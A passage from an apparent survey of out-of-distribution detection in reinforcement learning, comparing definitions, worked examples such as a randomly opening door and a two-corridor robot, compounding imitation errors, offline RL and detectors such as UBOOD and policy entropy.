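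- **State-based OOD** occurs when the policy is uncertain in a state. The agent may have had too little training there, or the outcome may be so random that more training would not help.
- **Environment-based OOD** occurs when the agent encounters a different transition function or reward function from the one in training. Possible causes include faults in the agent's inputs and outputs as well as changed physics.

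They then look for one mathematical condition that covers both types. Let $P_{\text{train}}$ be the transition function that the agent experienced in training, $P_{\text{deploy}}$ the one it meets in use, $\pi$ its policy, and $\delta$ a tolerance between 0 and 1. Their first attempt compares the two functions for a transition from $s_1$ to $s_2$:

$$\Pr\bigl(P_{\text{train}}(s_2 \mid s_1, \pi(s_1)) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(s_2 \mid s_1, \pi(s_1))\bigr) > \delta.$$

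In practice, they say, this means flagging a transition that would have been improbable in training. They reject the condition because a very random state would pass as ID if it were equally random in training. Their replacement compares the actual next state with the expected one:

$$\Pr\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}[s \mid s_1, \pi(s_1)] \neq s_2\bigr) > \delta.$$

Here $s_2$ is drawn from the transition function in use. A transition counts as OOD if the next state is likely to differ from the average next state in training.

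### Five cases

The definitions can be compared on five cases:

1. A lander falls at a speed that it reached only a few times in training, under the usual physics.
2. Gravity changes from −10 to −12.
3. A smudge appears on a car's camera, and the road stays the same.
4. A hailstorm blurs the camera and ices the road.
5. An agent pushes a door that opens half the time, as it did in thousands of training attempts.

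The table applies each paper's definition as stated in words. Müller and colleagues use the term "anomaly" rather than "OOD", so anomalous contexts count as OOD in their row.

| Definition | Rare state | Altered gravity | Smudged camera | Hailstorm | Random door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and colleagues | ID after one visit | ID until it leads to new state-action pairs | OOD if the image counts as the state | OOD if the image counts as the state | ID |
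| Danesh and Fern | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD | ID |
| Haider and colleagues | ID | OOD if severe | ID | OOD if the ice is severe | ID |
| Müller and colleagues | ID | OOD if the context is anomalous | OOD if the context is anomalous | OOD if the context is anomalous | ID |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | ID | OOD (semantic) | OOD (sensory) | OOD (both) | ID |
| Prashant and colleagues | OOD (state-based) | OOD (environment-based) | OOD (environment-based) | OOD (environment-based) | OOD (state-based) |

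The hailstorm causes the least disagreement because it affects almost everything a definition could refer to. Altered gravity is nearly as clear, except under Sedlmeier and colleagues' definition, which ignores the next state. The extra pull will usually carry the lander into states it has not encountered, which that definition does count as OOD, but a policy that compensates well could delay or prevent this.

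The smudged camera is harder to classify because the answer depends on what "state" means. A simulator has a true state, such as the car's position, which the agent must infer from an image. The smudge changes only the image. Haider and colleagues look at the true state and find the dynamics unchanged, so they would not count the smudge as out of distribution. Sedlmeier and colleagues' definition would count it if the agent takes the image itself as its state, as many agents that learn from pixels do.

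The rare state is OOD only under Prashant and colleagues' definition. It is ID under the four definitions based on a changed process or environment, because neither has changed. It is also ID under Sedlmeier and colleagues' definition, because the agent has been there, if only briefly. If the agent had never reached that speed, Sedlmeier and colleagues would classify the state as OOD, but it would still be ID under those four definitions.

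Prashant and colleagues' mathematical condition can disagree with their verbal definition here. Suppose the lander flies without wind, so its current state and action fully determine its next state, and it reached a certain high speed twice in training. When it reaches that speed again under the same gravity, the next state equals the expected one, so the transition counts as ID under the condition. Their detector may still flag it, because it relies on a network that reproduces next states less accurately when it was trained on few examples of them. The alarm then comes from the network's lack of examples, and a detector that used the exact training dynamics would not raise it. Mittag and colleagues, in their paper on transition irreversibility, describe the same gap in transition models, which cannot detect that an agent is in unfamiliar states if each step remains predictable.

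### A door that opens half the time

The random door is OOD under Prashant and colleagues' expected-state condition, no matter how often the agent has seen it. If closed is 0 and open is 1, the expected next state is the average, 0.5, which is never the door's actual state. The next state therefore always differs from the expected one, and the condition holds for every tolerance below 1.

Prashant and colleagues anticipate part of this problem by replacing the average with the most frequent next state when states are categories rather than quantities. Suppose the door opened in 5,100 of 10,000 training attempts. The most frequent next state is "open", but if the door keeps behaving in the same way, the actual next state will differ 49 per cent of the time. The transition is therefore OOD for any tolerance below 0.49. More training reduces the standard error of the estimated chance of opening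 from about 16 percentage points after 10 attempts to half a point after 10,000. The agent then has almost no epistemic uncertainty about the door, but the transition still counts as OOD.

The condition can also miss a real change. If the door jams open, the next state is always "open", which was the most frequent next state in training. The probability of a difference falls to zero, so the transition counts as ID, whereas the unchanged door counts as OOD. Their first condition, which compares the two transition functions, would reverse both classifications. So would the definition in their abstract, where a transition is OOD if its probability in use differs from its probability in training.

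Their reason for wanting random states flagged is that a policy may be unable to control what happens there. In the extreme case that they describe, every next state is equally likely whatever the agent does:

$$P(s_1 \mid s, a) = P(s_2 \mid s, a) \quad \text{for all next states } s_1, s_2 \text{ and all actions } a.$$

They reasonably worry that crossing such a state may have unexpected results, and they mention avoiding it as a practical solution. A car sliding on ice may respond so little to steering that a warning would be useful even if the car had slid many times in training. But this risk does not show that training failed to cover the state. The door also differs from their extreme case because the agent still has control. It can walk away, and the result is predictable. The expected-state condition does not account for this because it depends only on the action the policy chooses.

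Mittag and colleagues, by contrast, treat randomness as a source of misleading scores and not as a kind of OOD. In their paper on transition irreversibility, they point out that a large prediction error may come from either an anomalous transition or familiar dynamics with several typical outcomes, like the door's.

When states are continuous, the expected-state condition needs an additional number. A lander in gusty wind will practically never reach exactly the average next velocity, so the condition as written would classify every step as OOD. The obvious repair is to allow a margin $\varepsilon$:

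$$\Pr\bigl(\lVert \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}[s \mid s_1, \pi(s_1)] - s_2 \rVert > \varepsilon\bigr) > \delta.$$

Suppose the gusts make the lander's horizontal velocity vary around its expected value in a bell curve, and $\delta$ is 0.05. If the margin is one standard deviation, the velocity falls outside it about 32 per cent of the time, so ordinary flight is OOD. If the margin is two standard deviations, the velocity falls outside it about 4.6 per cent of the time, so ordinary flight is ID. With the wider margin, gusts twice as strong would put the velocity outside it about 32 per cent of the time and count as OOD, which is probably what an engineer wants. But the engineer has to choose the margin, and Prashant and colleagues' formula does not include one. Their detector has a cut-off that serves a similar purpose, based on errors recorded in the training environment.

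### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Later papers have mostly broadened the definition. Hodge and colleagues write that OOD relates to data in other kinds of machine learning, but to the agent's interactions with its environment in reinforcement learning. In their paper on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues fix the agent's policy and define an OOD condition as one in which any component of the loop between agent and environment diverges from the training set-up. This includes corrupted observations, changed dynamics, and faults in carrying out actions, such as a stuck engine. A lander that drifts into a rare state is still ID if no component has diverged.

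*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines OOD even more broadly, as a mismatch between the conditions represented in training and those in which the agent is used or evaluated. The mismatch may be in the starting states, observations, dynamics, rewards, or several of these at once. This definition includes Sedlmeier and colleagues' moved landing pad. It also includes a LunarLander task in which the penalty for using fuel is ten times larger than in training, even though the craft flies exactly as before.

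A definition this broad avoids many disputes about which changes to include, but it makes the label OOD less informative. The label does not identify what changed, so the taxonomy uses further categories to specify that. An operator who learns only that a lander is OOD in this sense cannot tell whether to distrust its sensors, its engines or its goal.

*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a narrower approach that allows exact labels. Its artificial tasks have states in which every number lies between 0 and 1 during training, so the training states fill a box with sides of length one. States outside the box are OOD. To grade them, the paper places a series of larger boxes $\mathcal{X}_{\epsilon_1}, \mathcal{X}_{\epsilon_2}, \dots$ around the same centre. A state belongs to category $m$ if it lies inside box $m$ but outside the next smaller one:

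$$s \in \mathcal{X}_{\epsilon_m} \setminus \mathcal{X}_{\epsilon_{m-1}}.$$

So a state with one number at 1.5 is further out of distribution than an otherwise identical state with that number at 1.1, if a box boundary lies between them. The method works well in these tasks because each run starts at a random point drawn evenly from the training box, so training covers the whole box. It would work less well for LunarLander, because a box around all the heights and speeds in the training data would include a very fast fall just above the ground, even if the agent had only fallen fast near the top of the screen.

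### What a definition has to fix

To label a case, a definition has to specify what it classifies, what it compares this with, and how large a difference counts.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag and colleagues) lists states, transitions, observations, rewards and trajectories as things researchers have tried to classify as in or out of distribution. Whole environments belong on the list too. The choice matters because one of these can be out of distribution when another is not. The stuck engine, for example, changes the environment but still produces ordinary transitions when it happens to match the command. An agent can also reach states it has never seen in an environment that hasn't changed.

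The reference may be a set of recordings, the transition function of the training simulator, or the conditions that the designers consider normal. It can include faults. Before their tests with correlated noise, Nasvytis and colleagues trained the policy with uncorrelated noise, so noisy readings were ID and only the correlation was OOD. For an agent trained with perfect sensors, both kinds of noise would have been OOD.

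Researchers have measured the size of a change in several ways. Prashant and colleagues varied physical parameters such as gravity, and in the synthetic environments size is measured as distance from the training box. Nasvytis and colleagues graded noise by its effect on reward. They trained agents with different amounts of uncorrelated noise and called the noise light if the agents earned about 1 per cent less than without it, medium if they earned about 25 per cent less, and strong if they earned about 50 per cent less.

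The size of a parameter change may not match the size of its effect. In their paper on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues found that the same severity setting can have different effects in different environments, and that a higher setting sometimes had a smaller effect. They therefore measured each fault's effect on the run, such as how far the states moved from those of a matching run without the fault. By that measure, a large change in gravity counts as small if the policy corrects for it at once.

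## How does the agent's own behaviour change what is in distribution?

An agent's policy and environment together determine what it experiences, so the same situation can be ID for one policy and OOD for another, even in the same environment. The policy also affects whether the agent encounters a change in the environment. A change in gravity affects a lander wherever it flies, but many other changes are local, and a policy may never take the agent where one has happened.

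### Two policies and one corridor

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination through a left-hand or a right-hand corridor. It takes the right-hand corridor in 10 per cent of episodes (complete runs of the task) under policy A and in 1 per cent under policy B. An engineer records many episodes of each policy and counts a place as ID for a policy if the robot entered it in at least 5 per cent of that policy's episodes. The right-hand corridor is then ID for A and OOD for B, although the building and the robot are the same. The 5 per cent cut-off is arbitrary, but any cut-off between 1 and 10 per cent would give the same result.

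The engineer therefore has to match the detector to the policy she installs. If she fits the detector to recordings of B and then installs A, it will flag the right-hand corridor in 10 per cent of episodes. These alarms are correct if OOD means unfamiliar states, because B's recordings hardly covered the corridor, but they are false under Haider and colleagues' definition, which requires a change in the dynamics.

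Now suppose that somebody polishes the floor of the right-hand corridor and makes it slippery. The chance that the robot completes 20 episodes without entering the corridor is

$$(1-0.10)^{20} \approx 0.12 \ \text{ under policy A}, \qquad (1-0.01)^{20} \approx 0.82 \ \text{ under policy B}.$$

If that happens, the environment has changed but all the data are familiar. A detector that relies on the robot's recordings, however sensitive, can't detect the slippery floor until the robot goes there. The polished floor does no harm in the meantime. But if somebody blocks the left-hand corridor, the robot will immediately need the other corridor, and under policy B it has little experience there even when the floor is dry.

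### Taking over from a stranger

The corridor is made up, but agents trained separately for the same task can differ at least as much. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, with ten agents for each combination of robot and learning algorithm. In their test, one agent (the "stranger") starts a run and another takes over in the middle. To avoid hopeless starting points, they recorded 200 runs of each stranger, kept the 100 with the highest return, and took five states from each. The second agent failed if the simulator ended the run early, for example because the robot had fallen over.

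The table gives failure rates for agents that took over from other agents trained with the same algorithm. The rates in brackets are for agents that continued from states in their own runs. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from recent runs of the current policy, while SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) also reuse older experience.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
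| Humanoid (two legs, many joints) | 38.0% (0.9%) | 60.5% (0.6%) | 81.6% (3.9%) |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 26.9% (0.8%) | 36.9% (0.3%) | 70.1% (0.0%) |
| Hopper (one leg) | 32.6% (0.4%) | 19.8% (0.5%) | 56.5% (0.9%) |
| Ant (four legs) | 2.7% (0.6%) | 10.0% (1.1%) | 3.5% (1.0%) |

The simulator was the same in training and test, and the agents had the same body, physics and reward. They differed only in the random events of their training. In the Humanoid runs, Lan and colleagues saw that each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture. An agent that took over from another had to move the robot out of that agent's posture and into its own without letting it fall.

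They also plotted the states of six Humanoid agents with t-SNE, a method that draws points with many coordinates on a flat map. The sets hardly overlapped, and they concluded that each agent's trajectories are out of distribution for all the others. The map is weak evidence by itself because t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The SAC agents' estimates of their own future reward are better evidence. They averaged about 590 on an agent's own Humanoid states, but only 305 on the SAC strangers' states from which the agent went on to run successfully. From those states the agents earned about as much reward as the strangers did, so the lower estimates did not reflect a worse outcome.

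Unfamiliar states need not be dangerous. Lan and colleagues report the same separation between agents in Ant, but a four-legged robot is easier to keep upright, and most agents coped with states reached by other agents.

### A moved shelf

The slippery corridor is a changed environment that may produce only familiar data. But a small change can also lead the agent step by step into situations far from anything in its training. Müller and colleagues give the example of an agent that drives over a shelf because the shelf has been moved. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent. Another policy might have driven around the shelf, so the blocked path and the damage came from the agent's own action, and each makes its next decision harder.

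A detector might flag the moved shelf before the collision, when the change is still small, or the mess afterwards, when the change is obvious but the damage is done. The size of the original change is therefore a poor guide to how soon an alarm is needed, which also depends on how quickly the policy's responses make things worse.

### How errors compound in imitation learning

The best-known mathematical analysis of this process comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions and receives no rewards. These recordings are the reference data. The learner will sometimes choose an action the expert would not have chosen, and may then reach a state the expert never visited. It has no examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

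Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the learner's. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the average probability, over the states the expert visits, that the learner's action differs from the expert's, or an upper limit on that average. The bound assumes each step costs between 0 and 1, and it holds however often the learner errs in other states.

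The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is the product of a probability and a loss. The learner makes $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average along the expert's path, so the probability that it ever leaves the path is at most $T\varepsilon$. Once it has left, each remaining step can add a loss of up to 1, for a total of at most $T$.

For a task of 500 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the learner would make half a mistake per run on average if its mistakes had no consequences. The bound allows an extra cost of 250. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the expert's own cost is zero and the first mistake ruins everything after it, the expected cost is about 107. It can reach 250 if the mistakes come at the start. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the earlier paper in which the learner's cost is

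$$(1-\varepsilon T)\,J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

which is what we would get if the learner ruined the whole run with probability $\varepsilon T$ and otherwise did as well as the expert. The bound is therefore tight. It becomes uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/T$, because no run of 500 steps can cost more than 500.

Costs grow more slowly if mistakes are easy to correct. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u = 10$, the limit in the example falls from 250 to 5. But here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the learner visits, which can't be measured from the expert's recordings. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing data by running the learner, asking the expert what it would have done in each state the learner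 reached, and adding the answers to the training set. This extends the reference data to the states that the learner's own behaviour leads to.

### Whether compounding is inevitable

Later work shows that the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert need not grow with the square of $T$. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, which penalises them for giving a low probability to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same network at every time step, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, and it does not grow at all if the total reward of a run stays within a fixed range. The result assumes that some setting of the network would reproduce the expert exactly. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall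 stayed the same or shrank slightly as the task became longer.

Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as the force of a motor. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the system is stable, so that disturbances fade by themselves, and both the expert and the learner are smooth and deterministic. For example, if each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, a deviation of one millimetre grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

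The two results are compatible because Simchowitz and colleagues prove only that some systems behave this badly, and Foster and colleagues' walker, which also has continuous actions, evidently did not. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof uses two possible systems that the learner cannot distinguish using its data. A policy that copies the expert well enough in one system destabilises the other.

The remedies change either how the learner acts or what the recordings cover. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses one of each. In action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. This can help in a stable system, where constant corrections from a slightly wrong policy can amplify a deviation that would otherwise fade. If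 the system is unstable without the expert's corrections, Zhang and colleagues instead add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the expert slightly off course, so the recordings also show how it acts near its usual path. Their proof does not require the learner to query the expert repeatedly, whereas DAgger does.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has made its own mistakes during training and may have learned to correct them, so in an unchanged environment it should drift away from familiar states less easily than an imitator. But if the environment changes, for example because someone moves a shelf, each action may take the agent further from the states it knows, as it would an imitator. The bounds limit how badly such a run can go, but they do not predict how often a trained agent will drift in practice.

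### Which experience is the reference?

So far, the reference data for the corridor have come from runs of a finished policy. Definitions of OOD more often use training data as the reference. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) aims to separate states seen in training from states the agent has not encountered, and Prashant and colleagues also compare a situation with training data. But an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so its training data come from many policies with different occupancies.

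Suppose that policies A and B are two stages in the training of one robot, which lasts 10,000 episodes. In the first 2,000, the robot explores and takes the right-hand corridor half the time. It follows policy A for the next 4,000 and policy B for the last 4,000. Some algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer, repeatedly draw training examples from it, and typically discard the oldest transitions when it is full. The engineer could use the whole training record, the replay buffer, or new runs of the final policy as the reference. The cut-off is again 5 per cent.

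| Reference data | Episodes that enter the corridor | Share | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 training episodes | 1,440 | 14.4% | ID |
| Replay buffer with the latest 8,000 | 440 | 5.5% | ID |
| Replay buffer with the latest 6,000 | 240 | 4.0% | OOD |
| New runs of the final policy | 1 in 100 | 1.0% | OOD |

So a place that the robot explored early and later avoided can be ID or OOD depending on the size of a memory store, which the engineer probably chose for other reasons. Further training can also change whether a place is ID. If the robot follows policy B for another 30,000 episodes, the corridor's share of the whole training record falls to 4.35 per cent and the corridor becomes OOD, even though the robot has entered it 300 more times. A cut-off based on the number of visits would avoid this, but it would count a visit on the first day of training the same as one on the last.

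A state may stop being ID after the policy stops visiting it. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) argue in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* that the set of ID states depends on the type of learning algorithm. An algorithm with a large replay buffer continues to train on states that the current policy no longer visits, so its estimates there may remain good. PPO updates its networks only with data from the active policy, so new training can overwrite what they learned about earlier states, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Bykovets and colleagues therefore regard only a narrow band of states along the current policy's paths as ID, and write that the set is "specific to the trained policy".

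They present this as an assumption and illustrate it with a sketch. Lan and colleagues' results only partly fit it. PPO failed more often than SAC for all four robots when it took over from a stranger, as one would expect if a replay buffer helps. But TD3, which also has a replay buffer, did worse than SAC for three robots and worse than PPO for Ant. Lan and colleagues suggest another reason for SAC's advantage, which is that its objective rewards varied actions and so encourages exploration.

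They also tested returning the agent to its own old states during training and letting it continue from there. This reduced the failure rate of SAC agents that took over from strangers to less than a third in most settings, without reducing ordinary performance. An agent's past experience seems more useful if the agent keeps practising it. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of forgetting, because starting from many different states also gives the agent more varied practice.

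### What most detectors use

Most of the recent detectors in this literature are trained on runs of the final policy. Mittag and colleagues, in their paper on transition irreversibility, fit every detector only on fault-free trajectories of a fixed policy. Müller and colleagues call this post-hoc training and contrast it with training the detector alongside the agent, which lets the detector learn from early exploration but means that its data change as the agent learns. Post-hoc training avoids that problem but requires extra runs, and Müller and colleagues note that it is hard to know how many are enough.

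For example, suppose the engineer fits a detector on thirty runs of policy B. The chance that the robot never enters the right-hand corridor in those runs is $0.99^{30}$, or 74 per cent. The detector would then have no examples of the corridor and might raise an alarm the first time the robot used it, although the robot had been there 1,440 times during training. With policy A, the chance that all thirty runs miss the corridor is only 4 per cent.

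Final runs are a reasonable reference for checking whether the robot is behaving as it did when the engineer approved it. To find out whether it has ever had a chance to learn about its present situation, she needs the training record instead, along with some check that it still remembers what it learned.

### Agents that keep learning

Müller and colleagues point out that lifelong reinforcement learning has no clear separation between training and testing, because the agent continues to adapt while it works. They also distinguish changes that the agent can influence through its behaviour, such as products it has knocked onto the floor, from changes that happen regardless of what it does.

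If the polished corridor stays slippery, a learning robot may slide on its first visits and cross safely after a few hundred. By then the slippery floor is part of its experience. If the engineer keeps adding new experience to the reference data, the floor becomes in distribution and the alarms stop. If she uses only the original data, the alarms continue as long as the change remains detectable, even though the robot has learned to cross safely.

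An updated reference can also hide a slow deterioration. Suppose a car's brakes lose 0.1 per cent of their original power on each trip. After 400 trips they have lost 40 per cent. A detector that compares the next trip with the average of the latest 50 measures a difference of only about 2.5 percentage points, and it will measure the same difference on every trip until the brakes fail. A detector with a fixed reference would measure the whole loss. An engineer could run both, using the fixed one to judge whether the car is still in the condition she tested and the updated one to look for sudden changes.

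Müller and colleagues warn against blindly adapting to new situations, and so making them in-distribution, because the objective may be flawed. An agent can remain competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, and more practice would make it more competent without correcting the goal. They suggest that an anomaly score could help decide whether an agent should keep adapting. To be useful for this, the score must be measured against a reference that the adaptation does not immediately update.

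### Learning from fixed recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try actions itself, so its fixed dataset is a natural reference for what is in distribution. Bykovets and colleagues assume that the agent's estimates remain consistent even for poor trajectories in the dataset, because it trains on all of them repeatedly. The main concern in offline learning is out-of-distribution actions, since a state may be common in the dataset while one of the actions available there is absent. For example, if every recorded driver braked at a certain junction, the dataset doesn't show what happens when a car accelerates through it.

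Such actions cause trouble during training, before anybody uses the agent. Many algorithms learn a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total discounted future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. After a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, a standard method moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum covers all actions, including those that nobody took in $s'$. The network has to extrapolate for those actions, so some of its estimates will be too high, and the maximum tends to select them. Suppose ten actions in $s'$ are all worth 50, and the network's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 65. An agent that could act would try the action, receive less than it expected and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't try it, so the overestimate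 raises the estimated value of $s$, then the values of the states before $s$, and the final policy may prefer actions for which there is no evidence.

Many methods respond by penalising all OOD actions or by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. *Beyond Penalization* objects that this also discourages actions that would improve on the recordings. Its method, DOSER, first uses a diffusion model to judge whether an action is unusual for its state. For an unusual action, a second network predicts the next state, $s'_{\pi}$. DOSER calls the action beneficial if

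$$\mathcal{E}_s(s'_{\pi}) \le \tau_s \quad \text{and} \quad V(s'_{\pi}) \ge V(s'_{\text{id}}),$$

and detrimental otherwise. The first condition requires that the predicted state itself looks familiar, with a reconstruction error $\mathcal{E}_s$ no higher than the cut-off $\tau_s$. The second requires that the state has at least as high an estimated value $V$ as $s'_{\text{id}}$, the state expected after the best familiar action. In practice, DOSER finds that familiar action by drawing ten candidates from its model of the recorded behaviour. It pushes the value of a detrimental action towards the lowest value possible in the task and gives a beneficial one a bonus.

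For the junction, DOSER might predict that accelerating leads to the road beyond, which is common in the recordings, and reward the action for getting there sooner. That would be useful if the drivers had braked out of habit, but disastrous if they had braked for cross traffic that the state does not include. The prediction comes from a network trained on the same recordings, which contain no example of accelerating at this junction. The method therefore replaces a guess about the action's value with a guess about its immediate result. The result is often easier to predict, because other states may show how the car accelerates, but the prediction can still fail where data are lacking. The paper's performance guarantee therefore depends on the errors of both the prediction model and the OOD detector. The paper reports that DOSER matches or exceeds earlier methods on a standard set of offline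 tasks, with the clearest gains on datasets of mediocre behaviour.

Deploying even a good offline policy raises the corridor problem again. If the policy improves on the recorded behaviour, it acts differently, so it visits states in different proportions from those in the dataset. A detector fitted on the dataset has therefore learned the wrong proportions for the agent it monitors. Fitting the detector on runs of the new policy would correct this, but collecting those runs requires letting the agent act.

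### Agents built on pretrained models

Some agents start from a large model that a company trained on data outsiders cannot inspect. The methods above usually start from how often a situation appeared in the training data, which nobody outside the company can count. Müller and colleagues consider a related restriction, in which a robot manufacturer keeps its network secret and a detector can use only the states and actions it observes.

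An outsider can still record the agent at work and use those runs as the reference. Suppose the agent uses websites, and the recorded runs include only online shops. A bank's website would then be OOD relative to the runs, but the model may have seen thousands of pages about banking during pretraining. Conversely, a shop's unusual checkout page may appear often in the runs but resemble nothing in the pretraining data. An alarm based on the recorded runs therefore shows that the agent is doing something new in its present job, but not whether its training prepared it for that.

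Research on compounding errors offers only indirect evidence about large pretrained agents. When a language model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Simchowitz and colleagues' result that errors can grow exponentially applies to continuous actions, and they note that for discrete choices such as words, errors grow at most polynomially with length. In simplified text-generation experiments, Foster and colleagues found that an imitator's performance was largely independent of the text's length, though the results were less clear-cut than in their other tasks. The researchers knew what that imitator had trained on. But when a large pretrained agent makes a mistake after a long series of actions, an outsider often cannot tell whether it has drifted into an unfamiliar situation or made an error in a familiar one.

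## What do existing detectors measure, and what do they miss?

Most published detectors compute their anomaly scores from the agent's uncertainty, its current state, a single transition, or a short stretch of the run. A detector misses any change that leaves its input the same. Suppose gravity strengthens from −10 to −12 while a lander is in a familiar state. A score that depends only on that state does not change, but one that also depends on the next state can rise at once.

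### Uncertainty about future reward

Nasvytis and colleagues credit Sedlmeier and colleagues with the first practical OOD detector for reinforcement learning. The method, UBOOD (uncertainty-based OOD classification), dates from 2020 and suits agents that learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of future reward. It has three steps:

1. The engineer trains the agent with a network that produces several estimates of $Q(s,a)$ instead of one.
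2. In use, the detector computes the variance of these estimates for the current state and the chosen action.
3. It raises an alarm if the variance exceeds a threshold, which is the average variance over the training data plus one standard deviation.

For estimates $q_1, \dots, q_K$, the score is

$$U_Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k^2 - \Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\Bigr)^2.$$

If all ten estimates are 50, the score is zero. If five are 40 and five are 60, it is 100.

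Sedlmeier and colleagues compared three ways of producing the estimates. In the bootstrap version, the network ends in ten separate output heads, and each training example is used to train a random subset of them. The heads should agree only where data are plentiful. A variant adds the output of a fixed random network, which training has to cancel. Where data are missing, this random output remains in the estimates. In the dropout version, a single network computes its estimate 40 or 80 times, with a different random set of units switched off each time.

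The bootstrap versions worked much better than dropout. On the altered grid worlds, their F1 scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.96, against 0.02 to 0.74 for dropout. On LunarLander with a moved landing pad, the variant with the random network scored highest, at 0.90, while dropout scored between 0.28 and 0.48. A detector that raises an alarm at every step has an F1 score of 0.67 if half the steps are OOD, so the bootstrap's lowest score, on the mildest altered grid, may not reflect any ability to detect OOD steps. A low score is expected on that grid because most of its start and goal positions had also occurred in training.

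Sedlmeier and colleagues also tracked the scores during training. With the bootstrap, uncertainty in the most altered grid gradually separated from uncertainty in the training grid, but with dropout it did not. They point to earlier work on image classifiers suggesting that the thinned-out copies of a dropout network have less capacity than separate networks and are too similar to one another.

UBOOD defines OOD as a state-action pair that did not occur in training. Its score depends only on the state, the action and the trained network, so changed physics cannot affect it until the agent reaches unfamiliar pairs. Prashant and colleagues tested a dropout version of UBOOD on rarely visited states and on environments with changed physical parameters. The table gives the AUROC results.

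| Task | Rarely visited states | Changed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.877 | 0.376 |
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.583 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.614 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.669 |

In Ant, Prashant and colleagues changed the strength of the motors to between half and one and a half times normal. UBOOD's AUROC of 0.376 means that the agent's uncertainty tended to be lower in the altered environments than in the original one. Perhaps weaker motors kept the robot in slow states whose value is easy to estimate, but they did not test this. They also warn against judging a detector on a task it was not meant for. Still, an engineer who relied on UBOOD alone would have been misled about whether the motors had changed.

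Dropout did well on rarely visited states in Prashant and colleagues' tests, although it had failed in Sedlmeier and colleagues' tests. The labels may explain the difference. Prashant and colleagues compared common, predictable states with rare, unpredictable ones, which are easier to tell apart than a grid's original and slightly shifted starting positions.

### The randomness of the policy

UBOOD needs an agent that estimates the value of each action. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* proposes a detector for agents that learn a probability for each action instead. It uses the entropy of those probabilities as the anomaly score:

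$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

An agent that gives its four actions equal probability has an entropy of 1.39. If it gives one action 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.17. The paper assumes that good behaviour is mostly not random, so training should lower the entropy in the states the agent encounters and leave it high elsewhere. The detector needs no separate fitting because the policy already supplies the probabilities.

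The paper tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. Each of 40 agents trained on a different set of four levels, and the test used the eight that learned to collect the coin reliably. States from an agent's four training levels counted as ID, and states from new levels as OOD. The finished policies had a median AUROC of 0.63, with a range of 0.52 to 0.76. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, had a median of 0.65.

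Policies saved after the first of 150 updates did better, with a median of 0.74. These policies had barely begun to learn the game, so training can hardly have lowered their entropy in familiar levels while leaving it high elsewhere. The paper suggests that the network first learns general image features, which happen to separate old levels from new ones, and later focuses on features that matter for reward. Whatever the reason, the result counts against the assumption behind the method. Average entropy fell during training, as the paper expected, but the finished policies were worse detectors.

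One explanation is that a fully trained policy may generalise. An agent that has learned to jump over gaps can be just as decisive at a gap in a new level, and its low entropy would then be justified. Entropy can also be high in a familiar state. If a lander could equally well correct its drift now or a moment later, a policy that gives each option a probability of one half has an entropy of 0.69. Like UBOOD's variance, entropy depends only on the current state, so it misses changed physics in a familiar state.

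### Distance and density of states

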